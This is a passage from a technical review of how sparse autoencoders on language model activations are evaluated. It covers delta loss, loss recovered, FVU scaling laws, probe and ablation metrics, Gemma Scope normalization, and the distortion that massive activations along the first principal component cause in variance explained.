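$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the delta loss at that position is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.19. The two measures would agree on average if real text followed the original model's probabilities. Real text doesn't, so the delta loss can be small or even negative when the reconstruction has changed many predictions, whereas the KL divergence is never negative.

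For SAEs of different widths at the same L0, Gao and colleagues found that both measures followed a clean power law in the squared error. But at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than other types of SAE at the same squared error. The power law relationship also broke down when they let a trained TopK SAE use more latents than in training. The squared error became much worse, but the model's loss was less affected.

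Squared error and delta loss can improve by very different amounts. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced an SAE's fixed nonlinearity with a learned one. Upgrading a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small this way reduced the squared error by only 3% but the delta loss by 29%, at nearly the same L0.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

A delta loss of 0.3 is hard to judge in isolation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in their paper on Gated SAEs, compare it with the damage from zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

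$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The measure comes from a 2023 study of a one-layer transformer by Bricken and colleagues, who replaced the activations of an MLP layer. An MLP layer processes each token separately and adds its result to the residual stream, so deleting it leaves the rest of the stream intact. Deleting the residual stream, however, removes everything the model has computed so far about the text, including which token it is processing.

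The choice of baseline can matter as much as the SAE. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 with the SAE spliced in. Zero ablation raises it to 12.0, and mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average one, raises it to 7.0. The same SAE then gets these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta loss | 2.3 − 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 1 − 0.3/10 | 97% |
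| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 1 − 0.3/5 | 94% |
| Score relative to the original loss | 1 − 0.3/2 | 85% |

The last row follows the blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), which divides the delta loss by the model's own loss and warns against comparing the result with other papers' figures without converting it first.

The more the baseline ablation raises the model's loss, the larger the denominator and the higher the SAE's score. In this example, an SAE that ignored its input and always output the mean activation would recover 50% of the loss when measured against zero ablation and, more sensibly, 0% when measured against mean ablation.

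In real models, zero ablation of the residual stream can be about as harmful as making the model guess at random. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. In a 2024 Google DeepMind research update, Conmy and Nanda spliced an SAE with an L0 of about 60 into GPT-2 XL. The loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06, whereas zero ablation raised it to more than 10, so they put the loss recovered at around 97.5%. They still did not think the SAE was particularly good, because most of its 131,072 latents were dead.

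For SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, the baseline does not affect the ranking, because loss recovered is then a rescaled delta loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could therefore use loss recovered to show that Gated SAEs beat standard ones at equal L0. But the denominator changes across layers or models. If zero ablation at another layer raised the loss only from 2.0 to 5.0, the same delta loss of 0.3 would give 90% instead of 97%.

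In Yin and colleagues' results, a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small and a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160m both have a delta loss of 0.114, but their loss recovered is 98.9% and 98.5%. These figures imply that zero ablation raises the loss by about 10 on GPT-2 small and about 7.5 on Pythia-160m. When loss recovered is near 100%, even large improvements in delta loss barely change it. On Gemma 2 2B, the learned nonlinearity cut a ReLU SAE's delta loss from 0.031 to 0.016, but loss recovered rose only from 99.7% to 99.8%.

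The score can exceed 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw this for an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer in Gemma 7B. They found that the text they used differed from the model's pretraining data and that even mean ablation lowered the loss at this layer. Such a score is weak evidence of accurate reconstruction.

Unlike the MSE, loss recovered does not depend on the units of the activations. Its percentages are still hard to compare across layers and models, because each layer has its own baseline.

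### Stating the damage as lost compute

Gao and colleagues object to using zero ablation as the baseline because even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can then score highly. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a normally trained model would need to match the spliced model's loss. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the zero-ablation measure, but GPT-4 with this SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

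The two figures differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. Late in training, a small improvement in loss can take most of the training compute, so a small delta loss can be equivalent to losing most of that compute. The 10% figure does not mean that the SAE captured a tenth of GPT-4's features or abilities. A model can lose some skills completely and keep others, and an average loss does not show which.

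This measure also requires researchers to know how loss depends on compute for models of the same family, which loss recovered does not. To find out, they have to train smaller versions or find published ones. OpenAI had a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but most researchers have nothing comparable for the models they study. Within one model, the measure ranks SAEs in the same order as delta loss. It expresses that loss in a more meaningful unit, though the conversion from loss to compute depends on the model family.

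### How squared error scales

For reconstruction itself, Gao and colleagues use the FVU, which they call normalized MSE. With GPT-4, they took activations from a point five-sixths of the way through the network and trained TopK SAEs with different widths n and numbers of active latents k. The results fit the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

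with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the other part is a floor that does not depend on width. At k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.47 for 32,768 latents and 0.42 for 131,072, with a floor of 0.20. At k = 256, the same widths give 0.36 and 0.30, with a floor of 0.17. Extra width therefore helps more when more latents are active. Doubling it reduces the part above the floor by about 11% at k = 32 and about 16% at k = 256.

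Gao and colleagues also fitted the best error they could reach with a given amount of SAE training compute C, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

With one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, an SAE reaches an error of about 0.24. With a hundredth of that compute, the error is 0.31. The paper calls this way of choosing an SAE arguably unprincipled because the best width changes with the amount of compute, so the comparison does not hold width fixed.

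The laws also limit comparisons between models. With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same normalized error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased. Two SAEs with equal FVU, one on a small model and one on a large model, were therefore not necessarily equally hard to obtain. FVU also does not predict delta loss across layers. In the last layers of GPT-2 small, the normalized error fell while the delta loss from splicing kept growing. The very large activations at the first token of a text are one complication.

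### Why the curve cannot be the goal

Gao and colleagues argue that a better sparsity–fidelity curve is not always a better result. For example, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent would have the best possible sparsity and fidelity, but its dictionary would be the same whatever the model had learned. Splicing in its reconstruction would not reveal this, because a perfect reconstruction has a delta loss of zero.

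No real SAE is close to this limit. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and covering all directions closely enough to reduce the squared error to a tenth of an activation's squared length would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. Real activations are clustered rather than evenly spread, so a dictionary could reach the same error with far fewer. The argument still applies, because any step towards such a dictionary improves the curve as much as finding real features does.

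The floor in the fitted law seems to contradict this argument, since an infinitely wide SAE should have no error. Gao and colleagues expected no floor, but the fit was much worse without one. They suggest that activations contain some unstructured noise, which SAEs learn to reconstruct only very slowly. On purely random data with 768 dimensions, error fell with width with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 small. If so, the floor describes SAEs of practical size and need not hold at every width.

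The other end of the curve is just as uninformative. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE could learn to copy its input if it were under no pressure towards sparsity. Such an SAE would be almost perfectly faithful without explaining anything.

### Probes, explanations and ablations

Because neither squared error nor delta loss can rule out such solutions, Gao and colleagues added three measures that look at individual latents.

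Probe loss tests whether an SAE contains features that one would expect the model to have. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, language and occupation. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\ln\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\ln\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

Here y is the correct label, z_i is the value of latent i before the SAE discards the smaller ones, and σ converts a number into a probability. Averaging over the tasks gives the score, and lower is better. On GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally did better, and TopK SAEs mostly beat ReLU SAEs. Both types did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the score improved during training, although the SAE never saw the labels. The measure is cheap, but Gao and colleagues found it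 noisy, and it rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE gets no credit for a real feature that nobody thought to test. (SAEBench later turned this kind of probing into a benchmark.)

A latent is also easier to trust if a simple rule predicts when it is active. Earlier automated scoring methods could give high scores to rules that were too broad. For a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the rule "any occurrence of *stop*" scored highly. It covered the cases in which the latent was active (good recall), but also many others (poor precision). Gao and colleagues therefore measured both recall and precision, using an improved version of Neuron to Graph. This method takes up to 16 passages that activate a latent, cuts each down to the shortest stretch that still activates it, and replaces tokens that don't affect the activation with wildcards.

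Latents were generally easiest to explain in wide SAEs with few active latents. At similar L0 and equal width, explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall and at least 90% of the precision of explanations of ReLU latents. However, the method can only express simple token patterns, so it favours latents that respond to particular words over those that respond to abstract ideas.

They then combined this test with splicing. They replaced the real latent values with values predicted from the explanations, passed these through the decoder, and ran GPT-2 small on the result. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the previous token. Most of what the SAE reconstructed remained unexplained. This test is harder than ordinary splicing because it counts only what the explanations capture.

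Ablation sparsity measures how narrowly a latent affects the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues set one active latent to zero and recorded how the model's scores for every vocabulary token changed, at that position and later ones. They then computed the squared L1/L2 ratio of these changes and divided it by the number of entries, so a low value means that the latent affects few predictions. The result was 10–14% for SAE latents on GPT-2 small, compared with 60% for removing single coordinates of the residual stream, which is close to the 64% expected for random vectors. The metric is based on the assumption that real features have narrow effects, which is plausible but unproven. A feature for the language of a text, for example, might properly affect thousands of tokens.

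### The decline at an L0 of 512

Increasing the number of active latents (k) made token-pattern explanations worse but improved ablation sparsity and, up to a point, probe loss. At k = 512, ablation sparsity and probe loss both got worse. GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 512 active latents hardly needs to be sparse. It can learn the directions along which the activations vary most and keep many of them on nearly all the time, much like principal component analysis.

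Gao and colleagues checked for such solutions by measuring how often the 768 most frequently active latents fired. Dense latents began to appear at around k = 256 and were common at 512, where the squared error became much less sensitive to width. The explanation score was misleading. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, latents were easy to explain on average, because a rule that predicts activity almost everywhere is nearly always right about a latent that is almost always active. The squared error alone would not have revealed the problem, because activating more latents still improves reconstruction.

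### Plotting and reporting

Gao and colleagues plot delta loss against L0 on two logarithmic axes. This spreads out SAEs with small delta losses, which would be crowded together just above the model's ordinary loss in a plot of the raw spliced loss.

Another proposal is to plot the share of mean-ablation damage that remains, h, against 1/L0 and fit a curve that biologists use for saturation:

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + K L_0}$$

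A single number K then summarizes a whole series of SAEs, and a larger K is better. If an SAE with an L0 of 40 leaves 6% of the damage, K is about 0.39, and the curve predicts that an L0 of 80 would leave about 3%. Fitting some data requires an additional exponent, in which case K alone cannot rank two methods.

Researchers still use loss recovered despite the objections to its baseline. Yin and colleagues (2026) report it alongside delta loss, following the SAEBench protocol, and measure it against zero ablation. Among their Pythia-160m SAEs with an L0 of about 640, every JumpReLU and TopK SAE they started from already scored 99.9%. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) adjusts the language model to work better with its SAE. It starts instead from the gap between the original and spliced losses, and cites the 10% compute figure for GPT-4 to show how serious that gap can be.

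## Comparing every layer of a model: Gemma Scope

Comparing the layers of a model requires SAEs trained by the same method on each layer. Training them takes a lot of compute, so most researchers study only a few layers, but Google DeepMind has released two suites that cover whole models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) contains JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for three layers of the 27B model. It includes over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels, and training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

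Both suites have SAEs for three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP; and the residual stream after both outputs are added to it.

### Activations grow with depth

Raw squared errors are not comparable across layers, because activations in the residual stream get longer as the layers add to it. In GPT-2 XL, their length grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, which compounds to a factor of about 8 over the model's 48 layers. If the variance grows in proportion to the squared length, an SAE at the last layer has an MSE nearly 70 times higher than one at the first layer with the same FVU. A plausible reason for the growth is that a layer cannot easily cancel what earlier layers added, but can outweigh it by adding something slightly larger.

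*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the average length and the spread of MLP outputs also differ between layers in GPT-2 small, with similar differences in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. In Gemma 2, activation lengths vary by several orders of magnitude across layers and sites.

### One scalar for each site

Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one number, C, which makes their mean squared length 1:

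$$x = \frac{x_{\text{raw}}}{C}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{\text{raw}}\|_2^2}$$

This matters even more here than with an L1 penalty. When the activations grow by a factor of c, an L1 penalty becomes c times weaker relative to the error. These SAEs penalize the number of active latents, which does not grow with the activations, so their penalty becomes c² times weaker. In GPT-2 XL, a penalty with the same λ would be nearly 70 times weaker at the last layer than at the first.

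After scaling, λ sets the same tradeoff between error and sparsity at every site. At λ = 0.0006, one of the values in the suite, activating another latent lowers the loss if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.06% of the average squared length of the activations. Layers can still have different L0 values, because some activations take more latents to reconstruct than others. McDougall and colleagues therefore set a target L0 and penalize deviations from it in either direction.

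The scaling also makes the JumpReLU thresholds easier to train. The approximate gradient for a threshold depends on latent values within a narrow window around it, and the right width for this window depends on the size of the values. The thresholds fail to train and the SAE is not sparse if the window is too narrow, and reconstruction gets worse if it is too wide. With scaled activations, Lieberum and colleagues could use a width of 0.001 for every SAE.

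The MSE on scaled activations is close to the FVU but differs from it because the FVU divides by the variance, which excludes the squared length of the mean activation. The scaled activations have a mean squared length of 1, so if the squared length of the mean activation is 0.4, the variance is 0.6, and an MSE of 0.12 corresponds to an FVU of 0.2.

To spare users from having to rescale activations themselves, the researchers build C into the released SAEs. During training, the SAE also subtracts its decoder bias from the input. Both steps disappear if the biases and thresholds θ change as follows:

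$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

The weight matrices stay the same. This works because a JumpReLU leaves values above its threshold unchanged, so multiplying the input and the threshold by C multiplies the output by C. If C is 100, a latent with a threshold of 0.02 and a value of 0.05 in training has a threshold of 2 and a value of 5 in the released SAE. L0 and FVU do not change, but latent values now depend on the scale of the activations at their site, so a value of 5 may be strong at one layer and weak at another.

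Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers at once. For crosscoders, McDougall and colleagues normalize each layer separately, which makes training more stable and prevents the layers with the largest activation norms from dominating the joint error.

### What other normalizations keep and discard

Dividing by a single number removes only the overall scale. Tokens with long activations still count for more: at the same relative error, an activation ten times as long adds 100 times as much squared error. Other schemes remove more:

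| Scheme | Differences in length between tokens | Differences in variance between directions |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar, mean squared length 1 | kept | kept |
| One scalar, mean length √d | kept | kept |
| Each activation divided by its own length | discarded, unless stored separately | partly changed |
| Whitening | partly changed | discarded |

The version with √d, where d is the number of dimensions, comes from Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. It keeps the same information as the Gemma Scope version, but its squared error at a given FVU grows with d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model has 3,584, so the same λ would be about 1.6 times weaker relative to the error on the 9B model.

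Dividing each activation by its own length, as Gao and colleagues do, gives every token equal weight. The SAE's input then lacks the lengths, so restoring them requires storing one extra number per token. Delisle and Tan (2026) tested this normalization in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, using TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and multiplying each reconstruction by the stored length before scoring it. The normalization made little difference on either model tested. On GPT-2, the FVU rose from 0.00435 to 0.00440 and the model's loss with the SAE spliced in rose from 4.114 to 4.129. On Pythia-1.4B, the FVU barely changed and the loss fell from 3.196 to 3.193.

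Whitening gives every direction the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, first subtract the mean activation μ and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently. They then divide the activation's coordinate along each component by its standard deviation:

$$z = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x - \mu)$$

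The columns of E are the components, and the diagonal matrix D contains their variances. A small constant added to each variance prevents division by nearly zero. The transform is reversible, so it loses no information. But the SAE's input no longer shows which directions varied most, so directions that contain mostly noise look as important as any other.

Sarawatula and Klindt compared SAEs with and without whitening on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. With TopK SAEs, whitening lowered variance explained from 84% to 79% and loss recovered from 99.0% to 96.8%, but raised the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent from 75% to 81%. The researchers suggest that reconstruction got worse because the SAE used some of its capacity on noise. They reverse the whitening before computing the error, so it changes which latents activate but not how much weight an error in each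 direction gets.

### Cosine-scored SAEs

Even after these scalings, a standard encoder responds to length. It computes the dot product of an activation and a latent's encoder direction, which doubles when the activation doubles. Most current transformers, however, apply RMSNorm before each attention and MLP layer, which divides the activation by its length (up to a constant) and then rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. These layers therefore read little besides the direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that the encoder should do the same, and replace the dot product with

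$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|_2^{\,a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder bias and $w_i$ is the encoder direction of latent i. Training learns a and b. With a = 1, the score is the dot product again, up to a constant factor. With a = 0, only the direction counts.

The test used BatchTopK SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 80 active. When all latents shared one *a*, it settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own *a*, the mean was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. The standard and cosine SAEs both explained about 77% of the variance, but the accuracy of single-latent classifiers rose from 66.7% to 81.3% with a separate *a* for each latent. Only 13% of the standard SAE's latents had a close counterpart in the cosine SAE. Its other latents responded mostly to tokens with long activations. Most of the difference in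 accuracy came from concepts for which the standard SAE had no good latent.

Naihin and Stambler also report that, on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. This is hard to reconcile with the overall FVU of 0.23. A reconstruction that long has an error of at least 8.5 times the activation's length, and if this held throughout the quarter, the overall FVU would be at least 18. They point to the low variance within this quarter, which can explain a very bad score for the quarter but not a good overall score. The two figures probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging.

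The method still depends partly on activation length. The decoder has to reconstruct the activation at full size, so comparisons between layers still need the FVU, and fixing a at zero made training collapse in some tests. When the researchers randomly rescaled activations by factors between 0.5 and 2, the cosine SAE lost more variance explained than the standard one. Accuracy rose by only 3.4 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B. The standard score did better in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older normalization that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.

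### Fidelity by layer, width and model size

Lieberum and colleagues plot delta loss and FVU against L0 and find that fidelity varies smoothly with depth. Delisle and Tan measured the FVU of some of the released SAEs themselves:

| Model | Layer | 16,000 latents: L0 | FVU | Wider SAE: latents | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 131,000 | 89 | 0.147 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 131,000 | 110 | 0.146 |
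| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 131,000 | 95 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 58 | 0.061 | 64,000 | 57 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 64,000 | 60 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 62 | 0.200 | 64,000 | 62 | 0.171 |

In Gemma 3 1B, the FVU more than triples between layers 7 and 22 at nearly the same L0. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layer depends on the width. With 16,000 latents, layer 21 scores clearly better than layer 9. With 131,000, the two layers have almost the same FVU, but layer 9 has fewer active latents. These figures are not a fair comparison between the two models, because a single dominant direction makes some of the scores look better than they should, especially in Gemma 3.

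Larger models' activations seem harder to reconstruct, as Gao and colleagues also found within the GPT-4 family. Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,000 latents reaches an FVU of 0.29 with 38 active latents, while an SAE of the same width near the end of the 9B model needs 61.

To isolate the effect of width, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 to 524,000 latents on one middle layer in each of the two smaller models. Wider SAEs had a lower delta loss at a given L0, and their latents were typically active less often. The researchers warn that the extra latents may not capture new features. A wide SAE may instead split a general latent into several specialized ones, or learn combinations of features that often occur together.

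The scores also depend on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, squared error was close to zero at the first few tokens and then rose quickly. It was nearly flat after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and levelled off more slowly for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, whereas MLP layers mostly process local patterns. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend but also seemed slightly lower at the start. An SAE can therefore look better when tested on short texts than on long ones. Delta loss also varied across the datasets tested, and was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

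One of their measures did carry over between model sizes. It asks whether all active latents matter about equally to the model's output. The researchers multiply each latent's value by its estimated effect on the score of the correct next token, convert the absolute results into shares p that add up to 1, and compute

$$r = \frac{e^{S(p)}}{L}, \qquad S(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where L is the number of active latents. If four latents have equal shares, r is 1. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, r is 0.64, as if about 2.6 latents were doing the work. The effect became more diffuse as more latents were active, most of all in the residual stream, and this pattern did not seem to depend on the size of the model or the width of the SAE.

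### Equal FVU, unequal damage

The two measures of fidelity differ most clearly across sites. In both suites, FVU was roughly similar at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to each attention or MLP layer contributing only a small share of the stream. Suppose the stream has a variance of 10,000 and an MLP output has a variance of 100. At an FVU of 0.2, the squared error is 2,000 for the stream and 20 for the MLP output. Adding the reconstructed MLP output to the stream therefore introduces an error of only 0.2% of the stream's variance, compared with 20% when the SAE reconstructs the stream itself.

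FVU and delta loss can also rank layers differently at the same site. In the last layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that FVU improved while delta loss got worse.

Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of error an SAE makes. Shortening an activation by 40% gives a squared error of 16% of its squared length. Adding a perpendicular error 0.4 times as long as the activation gives the same squared error, but also turns the activation by about 22 degrees. RMSNorm removes the first error from the next layer's input, but not the second. The first error still has some effect, because whatever later layers add will make up a larger share of a residual stream that is too short. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, without any SAE, the KL divergence was 219 times as large as when they swapped the lengths.

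The effect of the error on the model's loss also depends on which directions the error is in. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening raised the FVU from 0.00040 to 0.00096, but the loss with the SAE spliced in fell from 2.505 to 2.465. The whitened SAE reconstructed the highest-variance directions less accurately and the others more accurately, which lowered the loss overall.

Lieberum and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the version tuned for chat. Loss rose only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the FVU was noticeably worse. They suggest that tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. A difference in scale does not seem to be the cause, because rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's did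 not help.

McDougall and colleagues addressed the mismatch directly by briefly training a few finished SAEs on both measures at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here β sets the weight of the KL divergence. α is recomputed throughout training but treated as a constant when calculating gradients. If the MSE is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.02, α is 5, so at β = 1 both terms contribute 0.1. A given β therefore produces the same ratio between the two terms at every layer, even where the MSE and KL divergence differ greatly in size.

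## How very large activations distort variance explained

The FVU corrects for the overall size of the activations, but not for how their variance is spread across directions. It divides the error by the total variance, so a direction that holds most of the variance can almost entirely determine the score. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and found that one direction, the first principal component (PC1), held 70–99.9% of the variance.

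### Where massive activations come from

PC1 dominates because a few tokens have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. In GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, fewer than 2% of tokens had activation vectors with such unusually large norms. Early MLP layers write the large values. Later attention heads use the tokens that carry them as attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention whatever the text is about.

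In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance of the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. Its share stayed above 85% until layer 8 and dropped to 6% after the model's final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, its share never exceeded about 5%, so the concentration arises during training.

The model depends on this direction, although it carries little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 component of Qwen-2.5-7B at its average value, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. But classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topic did just as well without PC1 as with it, and poorly with PC1 alone. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the "content variance".

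### Splitting the FVU along PC1

Any reconstruction error has one part along PC1 and one part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the two parts add up to the squared error. The same holds for an activation's distance from the mean. Let V be the total variance, w₁ the share of it along PC1, and E the mean squared error in each part. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_{\text{PC1}} + E_{\text{content}}}{V} = w_1\,\frac{E_{\text{PC1}}}{w_1 V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_{\text{content}}}{(1-w_1)V}$$

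The two fractions on the right are the FVUs of the two parts, so

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs in the study reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their squared error lay along it. Without that term,

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

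Suppose the variance is 1,000, of which 990 lies along PC1, so that w₁ is 0.99. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and has a content FVU of 0.30 makes a squared error of 0.30 × 10 = 3. Its total FVU is 0.003, a hundredth of its content FVU. It explains 99.7% of the total variance but misses 30% of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 99%.

The measured ratios matched the approximation to within 0.2%:

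| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, the best score in the table, but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, which is the worst. The Gemma 2 9B SAEs have the highest total FVU and one of the lower content FVUs. (Even the Qwen SAEs did more than a simple linear method. Keeping the 64 principal components after PC1 left 59% of Qwen's content variance unexplained.)

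Total FVU and content FVU can also rank the layers of a model differently. Among the released SAEs with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, the layer 21 SAE has a lower total FVU than the layer 9 SAE but a higher content FVU (0.282 versus 0.236). In Gemma 3 1B, total FVU is more than 50% higher at layer 22 than at layer 13, while content FVU is 0.27 at both.

Dividing by the variance therefore makes a score scale-invariant, but scores still aren't comparable between layers or models whose variance is distributed differently. The length of the test texts also affects the score. Delisle and Tan tested one released SAE for Pythia-160M on chunks of 128 tokens and on chunks of 2,049, where first tokens are much rarer. With the longer chunks, the share of variance on PC1 fell from 88% to 33%, and the total FVU rose fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119, although the content FVU improved slightly, from 0.194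 to 0.178.

SAEs trained on the same layer and tested on the same text have the same w₁, so the total FVU still ranks them correctly if they all reconstruct PC1 well. However, the differences in total FVU become very small. On Qwen-2.5-7B, cutting the content FVU by a third raises variance explained only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

### Averaging per token or per dataset

Massive activations have less influence on FVU when it is calculated separately for each token and then averaged, because every token has equal weight. They still affect the score by shifting the mean activation.

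Take 100 tokens that each have a squared length of 10 outside PC1, with an average of zero there. One of them also extends 300 along PC1, and the others have no PC1 component. The mean then lies 3 along PC1, so every ordinary token has a squared distance from the mean of 10 + 9 = 19, and the massive one has 88,219. Let the SAE reconstruct PC1 perfectly and make a squared error of 3 on each token, for a content FVU of 0.30. The two ways of averaging give

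$$\text{per dataset: } \frac{100 \times 3}{99 \times 19 + 88{,}219} \approx 0.003, \qquad \text{per token: } \frac{1}{100}\left(99 \times \frac{3}{19} + \frac{3}{88{,}219}\right) \approx 0.156$$

The per-token figure is much closer to 0.30 but still only about half that, because the massive token shifts the mean away from all the other tokens.

The same shift appears in real models. When Delisle and Tan scored their Qwen SAEs only on tokens with activations of ordinary norm, the total FVU was 0.014 and the content FVU was 0.278. The test excluded tokens with massive activations, but the mean still came from training data that included them. Averaging a separate FVU for each coordinate would confine the effect of massive activations to a few coordinates out of hundreds, but the score would then depend on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates.

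*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) still averages over the dataset, dividing the summed variance of the errors by the summed variance of the activations. With about 20 active latents, its BatchTopK baseline explained 94% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 73% on Gemma 2 2B. If PC1 held 80% of the variance at the Pythia layer, 94% would correspond to a content FVU of 0.30, slightly worse than the total FVU of 0.27 on Gemma, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the Pythia SAE is better.

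### The most important latents recur least

Researchers often rank latents by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when they set one latent to zero in the spliced reconstruction. To test whether any training run would find the top-ranked latents, Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs per model from different random initializations. Each SAE had 64 active latents and four times as many latents in total as the activations had dimensions.

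A latent counted as shared with another run if some decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The sharing rate is the percentage of latents that were shared. On GPT-2, it was 47% for all live latents but 5.5% for the 50 most important. On Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 62% and 4%. Across the ten models, the sharing rate of the top 50 fell as PC1's share of the variance rose (a correlation of −0.93).

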